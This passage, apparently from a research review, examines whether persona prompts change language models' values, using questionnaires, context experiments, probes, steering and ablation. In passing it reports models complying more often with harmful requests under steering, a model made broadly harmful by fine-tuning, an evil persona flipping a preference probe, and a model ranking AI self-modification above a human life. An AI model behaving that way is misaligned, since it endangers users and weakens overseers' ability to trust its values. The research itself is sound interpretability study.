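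They take the steady self-reports as evidence against surface-level instruction-following, because some items, such as one about avoiding new challenges, share no words with the persona prompt. This rules out simple word matching but not surface compliance as defined here, because the rest of the form makes it easy to guess what the questionnaire is about.

When the models were told only "You are a student", with no description of ADHD, they reported an average symptom score of 18.2, almost the same as the moderate ADHD persona's 18.0. But observers rated the plain student's accounts of a school day at 4.4, compared with 16.6 for the moderate persona's. Part of that gap may come from the task, since the writing instructions mentioned ADHD only for the ADHD personas. Still, a questionnaire can underestimate a persona's effect if the model's default self-description doesn't match what it writes.

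### Surveys, essays and chat

Opportunity also matters when the tasks differ. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) tested five open models with personas based on happiness, occupation, personality or political stance. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and replied to everyday questions, such as what music they liked, in one or two turns. GPT-4o labelled everything except the survey answers, for example as left-wing, right-wing or neutral.

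The measure of consistency was the entropy of the labels, on a scale where 1 means an even split. Responses were most consistent in surveys, essays and posts. In chat, assigned attributes were not significantly more consistent than attributes the persona prompt never mentioned. For example, a left-wing persona's politics would vary about as much in chat as those of a nurse persona whose prompt didn't mention politics. Correlations between consistency on different kinds of task were mostly low, so consistency in surveys was a poor predictor of consistency in chat.

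However, the measure treats neutral answers as inconsistency, because Reusens and colleagues counted each one as a random choice between the labels. Suppose a left-wing persona sounds left-wing in four answers out of ten and says nothing political in the other six, perhaps because the questions are about topics like music, where people don't usually reveal their politics either. On average, the six neutral answers add three to each side, which gives a split of seven to three and an entropy of .88. That is close to the maximum, although the persona never contradicted itself.

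A model can be consistent by ignoring the persona, so low entropy doesn't prove a persona effect. For example, a model that was polite every time under an antagonistic persona would get a perfect consistency score. Unless told otherwise, the models tended to sound happy, agreeable and conscientious, and they had trouble sustaining antagonistic or careless characters.

### Life events and writing tasks move the baseline too

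A value shift can change with the framing even if the persona's own answers don't. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows this for personality. It gave four models and two agent systems a 60-item Big Five questionnaire after placing them in one of 12 contexts. The contexts were six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or losing a job. Most of the tests used no persona, but GPT-4o-mini was also tested with preset personalities that had high, medium or low levels of each trait.

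The presets had a large effect on neuroticism, which averaged 55.1 under the high preset and 13.5 under the low one, on a scale that ends at 60. When the context described a recent divorce, neuroticism fell by about 2.7 points under the high preset and rose by up to 6.2 under the low one. This persona-by-framing interaction would narrow the gap from about 42 points to as little as 33, without reversing it. The limits of the scale probably contributed, since a score of 13.5 has little room to fall.

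GPT-4o-mini reacted more strongly without a preset, and its neuroticism rose by 11.6 points after the divorce. That rise accounted for most of the roughly 14-point drop in the high preset's lead over the default model. A researcher who measured only the lead could easily conclude that the persona had collapsed.

A divorce is also a fact about the persona, so this context works partly as a second persona prompt, and some change in neuroticism may be an appropriate response. Locations are a cleaner test, and they moved conscientiousness by less than two points under the high and low conscientiousness presets.

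Writing tasks can change a model's preferences without describing a person. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five default models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, in five deployment contexts. The models chose between pairs of outcomes either with no stated task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The 50 outcomes ranged from receiving one dollar to nuclear war. The researchers used the choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred each outcome. These estimates are closer to Schwartz's priorities than personality scores are.

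The rankings of outcomes in two contexts correlated at .96 on average, yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Both results are possible because the outcomes range so widely. Nuclear war, for example, stays near the bottom in every context, which keeps the overall correlation high even when closely matched outcomes change places. A wide range also produced the high persona share in the ADHD study. Among outcomes about human lives in different regions, the correlation between the two most dissimilar contexts averaged only .71 across models.

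The size of the preferences also changed. Trhlik and colleagues calculated how many units of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and the typical change between two contexts was 1.55 times. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

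These changes are larger than prompt wording would explain. In a related experiment on preferences between countries, the deployment context significantly changed the choices of Llama 3.3 70B in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a model writing a Reddit post has different preferences in that context or is predicting what a Reddit user would write.

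The condition with no stated task was one of the most divergent of the five, so it isn't a neutral baseline for the others. For the same reason, value shifts should be measured against a separate baseline in each setting. If the officer persona raises security by 1.8 points on a questionnaire, the model without a persona has to be tested again in the chat, the news article and the school essay to determine whether the shift is the same size there.

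No published study appears to have crossed personas, value items and framings in this way. A suitable design would take the biographies with and without the sentence about safety, ask the same 20 security items in eight framings, and run every combination twice. The researcher could then report the average shift and how much it varies across framings. An average shift of 0.8 would predict the shift in a new situation much better if the standard deviation across framings were 0.1 than if it were 0.9.

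## Evidence from inside the model

All the tests so far examine text that a model writes. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine the numbers it uses to calculate that text. A language model is a stack of layers, and for each token every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers called activations. If the officer prompt causes a trait-like change, the activations might contain a state that changes with the prompt and influences advice about locks, boats and savings alike. But the prompt could also work through a general tendency to follow instructions, or just make certain words more likely.

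### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher records the activations $h$ for many true and false statements, then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make the score $w \cdot h + b$ high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The probe can then score new statements, with and without a persona prompt. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the probe may rely on something that accompanies that information. A security probe, for instance, could be detecting words such as "danger".

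Steering changes the activations while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction $v$ is often the average activation for responses that express a value minus the average for responses that don't, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If adding $v$ makes a model's advice more cautious, that direction can cause caution, but this doesn't show that the officer prompt works through it. How well a direction works as a probe can also differ from how well it steers. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which directions for the Big Five traits worked well as probes but less well for steering.

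### Historical characters and false beliefs

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. The models played 15 historical characters, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin. For each character, the researchers compared false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If role-play changes what a model represents as true, the statements the character would have believed should move towards the true side of the probe.

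The researchers created some characters with a persona prompt alone. For others, they also trained the model, either lightly on 300 answers in the character's voice or through deeper character training, which taught the model to prefer the character's responses to its own and added self-descriptions. To test commitment, they presented a belief from the character's period as something the model had just said, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depend on the belief.

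The first results column shows how much further the period beliefs moved towards "true" than the matched falsehoods did. On this scale, 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true statement.

| Model and training | Extra movement towards "true" | Beliefs defended | Beliefs used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, light | about 0 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama, deeper | +0.20 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
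| Qwen, light | +0.05 | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen, deeper | +0.09 | 41.6% | 53.8% |

Prompted characters defended their period beliefs even less often than the lightly trained ones, although Llama identified itself as the character in every test. The prompt did change the activations. In Llama, probe scores fell for every kind of statement, including true ones, but at one layer they fell less for period beliefs (0.91 raw units) than for the matched falsehoods (1.88). In Qwen, the prompt's effect was only 0.03 on the calibrated scale and had the expected sign for just 9 of the 15 characters.

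The probe can detect larger shifts. In a version of Llama that became broadly harmful after training on bad medical advice, the probe's scores for false claims about historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards "true". The small shift under prompting is therefore unlikely to be due only to the probe's insensitivity.

The challenge test has a weakness, because backing down can be in character. Darwin's prompt, for example, describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. But the lightly trained models defended 64.9% of the true statements their characters believed, so modesty can't explain why they gave up the false ones so readily.

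These results may not carry over to values. A model has learned that the aether doesn't exist, so a character who believes in it contradicts that knowledge. There is no comparable fact about how much security matters, and a persona could change a model's priorities without changing anything it represents as true.

### Preferences that change with the persona

Preferences are closer to values. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They used the choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred each task, then trained a probe to predict those preferences, all without a persona. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured preferences at .87 for Gemma and .94 for Qwen.

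In Gemma, the probe scored harmless responses 4.52 points above harmful ones. With a prompt for an evil character, it scored harmful responses 1.15 points above harmless ones. The scores did not reverse for a comparison probe trained on a separate text-embedding model's representation of the same conversations, which suggests that the wording alone doesn't explain the change.

Another of their tests resembles adding the safety sentence to a biography. They kept nine sentences of a ten-sentence biography fixed and changed the last to say the person was either fascinated or bored by a topic. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both versions mention the topic, so simple word matching would not tell them apart.

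Steering Gemma by adding the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's changed its choices under every persona tested. It could even make the evil persona choose a harmless task, which counts against the idea that the direction only measures obedience to the persona prompt. But the same steering didn't work on Qwen, and Qwen's evil persona narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless responses without reversing it. The evidence for an internal change in preferences is therefore much stronger for Gemma.

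### What value prompts add to unprompted values

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, studied Schwartz's ten values directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. They gave the models real user questions from a set of 26,334, once without a system prompt and once with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation" and a definition of the value. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed the value. For each value, they then took the average activations for answers that expressed it and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. They did this separately for the unprompted answers, to get an intrinsic direction, and for the prompted answers, to get a prompted direction.

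The two directions for a value partly overlap. To isolate what is specific to prompting, Han and colleagues removed the part of the prompted direction $v_p$ that lies along the intrinsic direction $v_i$:

$$v_{p\text{ only}} = v_p - \frac{v_p \cdot v_i}{v_i \cdot v_i}\,v_i$$

They did the same in reverse for the intrinsic direction, then steered Qwen2.5-7B with each version. The table gives the average gain in the target value across ten values and five languages.

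| Direction added | PVQ ratings, six-point scale | Written answers to PVQ items, scored 0–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the ratings, the part specific to prompting had more than three times the effect of the part specific to unprompted answers. In written answers, the two effects were almost equal. One would expect this if prompting partly produces surface compliance, which is strongest when the model only has to choose a rating. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers chose the steering layer and strength using PVQ scores.

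The shared part encodes what the values mean. Across the ten values, the shared directions roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle, while the directions that separate prompted from intrinsic values did not. As with the item embeddings, a circle doesn't prove that a trait exists. Better evidence comes from a benchmark of text adventure games, where steering towards power increased power-seeking and steering towards benevolence reduced it.

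Much of what prompting adds is the same whichever value the prompt names. When Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic direction from its prompted counterpart, the ten differences had an average pairwise cosine of .48. Steering along the average of these differences made models follow unrelated instructions better, including instructions about grammatical gender in translation, and comply more often with harmful requests. It hardly helped with strict formatting tasks that the models couldn't otherwise do. The shared part looks like a general component for following instructions.

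The two directions also affect how varied the responses are, as measured by the share of two-word sequences that are distinct. This share was .36 with intrinsic steering and .34 with prompted steering. Removing the overlap between the directions changed it to .40 for intrinsic steering and .20 for prompted steering. For achievement, prompted steering favoured words such as "achievement" and "goals", while intrinsic steering favoured words such as "work" and "project". Some neurons specific to prompted security responded to terms like "warning" and "threat", which is consistent with the model relying on recognisable cues.

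The sentence "safety matters a great deal to you" resembles these prompts, so it probably acts through both the shared and the prompt-specific parts. A prompt that gives an occupation or age without stating the value might rely less on the prompt-specific part, but these experiments didn't test that. The intrinsic directions may partly capture the topic of the question as well as the value, because unprompted answers probably express a value such as security mostly when the question calls for it.

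### Trait features in new situations and social tasks

A similar test of transfer inside the model is to find a direction in one set of situations and steer with it in others. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, did this for the Big Five in an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

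For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions. Each pair had one reaction high on the trait and one low, both set in the same situation. They then looked for features active in one kind of reaction but not the other. The chosen conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of the high reactions and 31 of the low ones, and in 349 and 20 after paraphrasing. For the neuroticism feature, the difference between the high and low counts shrank from 274 to 151 after paraphrasing, so that feature depended more on the wording.

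They then strengthened or reversed each feature while the model gave advice in new situations by choosing between options that were high or low in the trait. The table shows the difference in the percentage of high-trait choices between the high and low versions.

| Trait | Gap from steering the feature | Gap from a persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 16 points | 15 points |
| Conscientiousness | 7 points | 4 points |
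| Extraversion | 26 points | 36 points |
| Neuroticism | 34 points | 9 points |
| Openness | 3 points | 21 points |

Steering each of the five features changed its trait in the expected direction, though openness barely moved. Steering and the persona prompt did not always change the same traits most. If the prompt worked only by activating these features, the two columns should be more alike, although the gaps between them also depend on the chosen steering strength.

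The same steering changed performance on wider social tasks. The extraversion feature improved expressive skill and perspective taking but worsened attention to detail, and the agreeableness feature improved anger management. Zhang and colleagues argue that these patterns match findings about people. Some matches are likely to occur by chance, though, because there are many abilities to compare. Higher neuroticism also improved the capacity for social warmth, which is harder to reconcile with the human trait. Still, the experiment shows that one internal change can affect several kinds of task.

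### Measuring a persona by its activations

Researchers can also use activations in place of questionnaire answers. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* does this by drawing a line between a model's average activations under a prompt that suppresses a trait and under one that promotes it. The method calculates how far along that line the model falls under a neutral prompt. With $c$ for that position, from 0 to 1, the trait score is

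$$s = s_{\text{low}} + c\,(s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}})$$

where a language model judges the scores at the two ends from the model's responses.

Scores from the activation method varied less across rewordings. For extraversion in Qwen-2.5-7B, their standard deviation was 2.5 points out of 100, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 for two questionnaires and 15.3 for open questions. But the average scores ranged from 43 with the activation method to 67 with one of the questionnaires, and we can't determine from stability which is right.

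The method would show whether the officer persona moves the model's activations along a line from careless to security-minded. However, it averages activations over the words of the response, so they could also move along the line only because the model writes more about safety. Measuring the activations before the response begins, on text identical in both conditions, would reduce this problem.

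A persona may also cause changes that have nothing to do with its values. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded activations while three models played 275 roles. The roles differed mainly in how far they lay from the default assistant, with consultants and reviewers at the near end and ghosts and bards at the far end. Steering models away from the assistant made them take on roles more fully. A general shift away from the assistant might explain why the eight demographic personas tested by Song and colleagues changed replies in almost the same way. An internal test of the officer prompt therefore needs a comparison persona, such as the florist.

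### Does the prompt use the direction?

A probe, like a questionnaire, needs measurement invariance. If a persona changes how activations relate to truth or security, the same probe score can mean different things with and without it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found such changes in Gemma 3 27B. After a conversation in which a model claimed to be conscious, their probe's scores for questions about consciousness reversed, while those for general science facts hardly changed. When two copies of a model argued about consciousness, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. An explicitly fictional story had much less effect.

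This seems to conflict with the small shifts that Sturgeon and colleagues found, but a persona description is different from a long conversation in which the model has apparently argued for a position. The size of a measured shift also depends on the probe and its scale, much as it depends on the anchor items in a DIF analysis. After deeper character training, the period beliefs in Llama moved further towards "true" than matched falsehoods by 0.04 with the original probe, 0.20 with a retrained one, and 0.39 with the original direction and a recalibrated scale. The sign was the same in all three measurements.

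A prompt also seems to do more than add one fixed direction to the model's activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared prompting with methods that add such a direction, at equal levels of coherence. In Llama-3.1-8B, prompting gave an average trait score of 95.7, while the best of these methods reached 51.1.

A consistent pattern in behaviour need not appear as a simple pattern in the activations. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) examined 24 versions of one model, each trained towards a different trait. Traits that were opposites in behaviour, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs of traits. Failing to find a direction for security in the activations would therefore be weak evidence against a security trait.

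The most direct test is to block the suspected route while the officer prompt is in force. Let $\hat v$ be the security direction scaled to length 1, and $m$ the model's average position along it without the persona. The researcher resets that position and leaves everything else alone:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v - m)\,\hat v$$

If the security shift then disappears from both the questionnaire and the nephew's advice, the prompt was acting through a state that both depend on. If blocking the instruction-following direction removes the questionnaire shift instead, and the advice never changed, surface compliance is the better explanation. Blocking a random direction of the same size would check that the intervention hadn't just damaged the model's answers.
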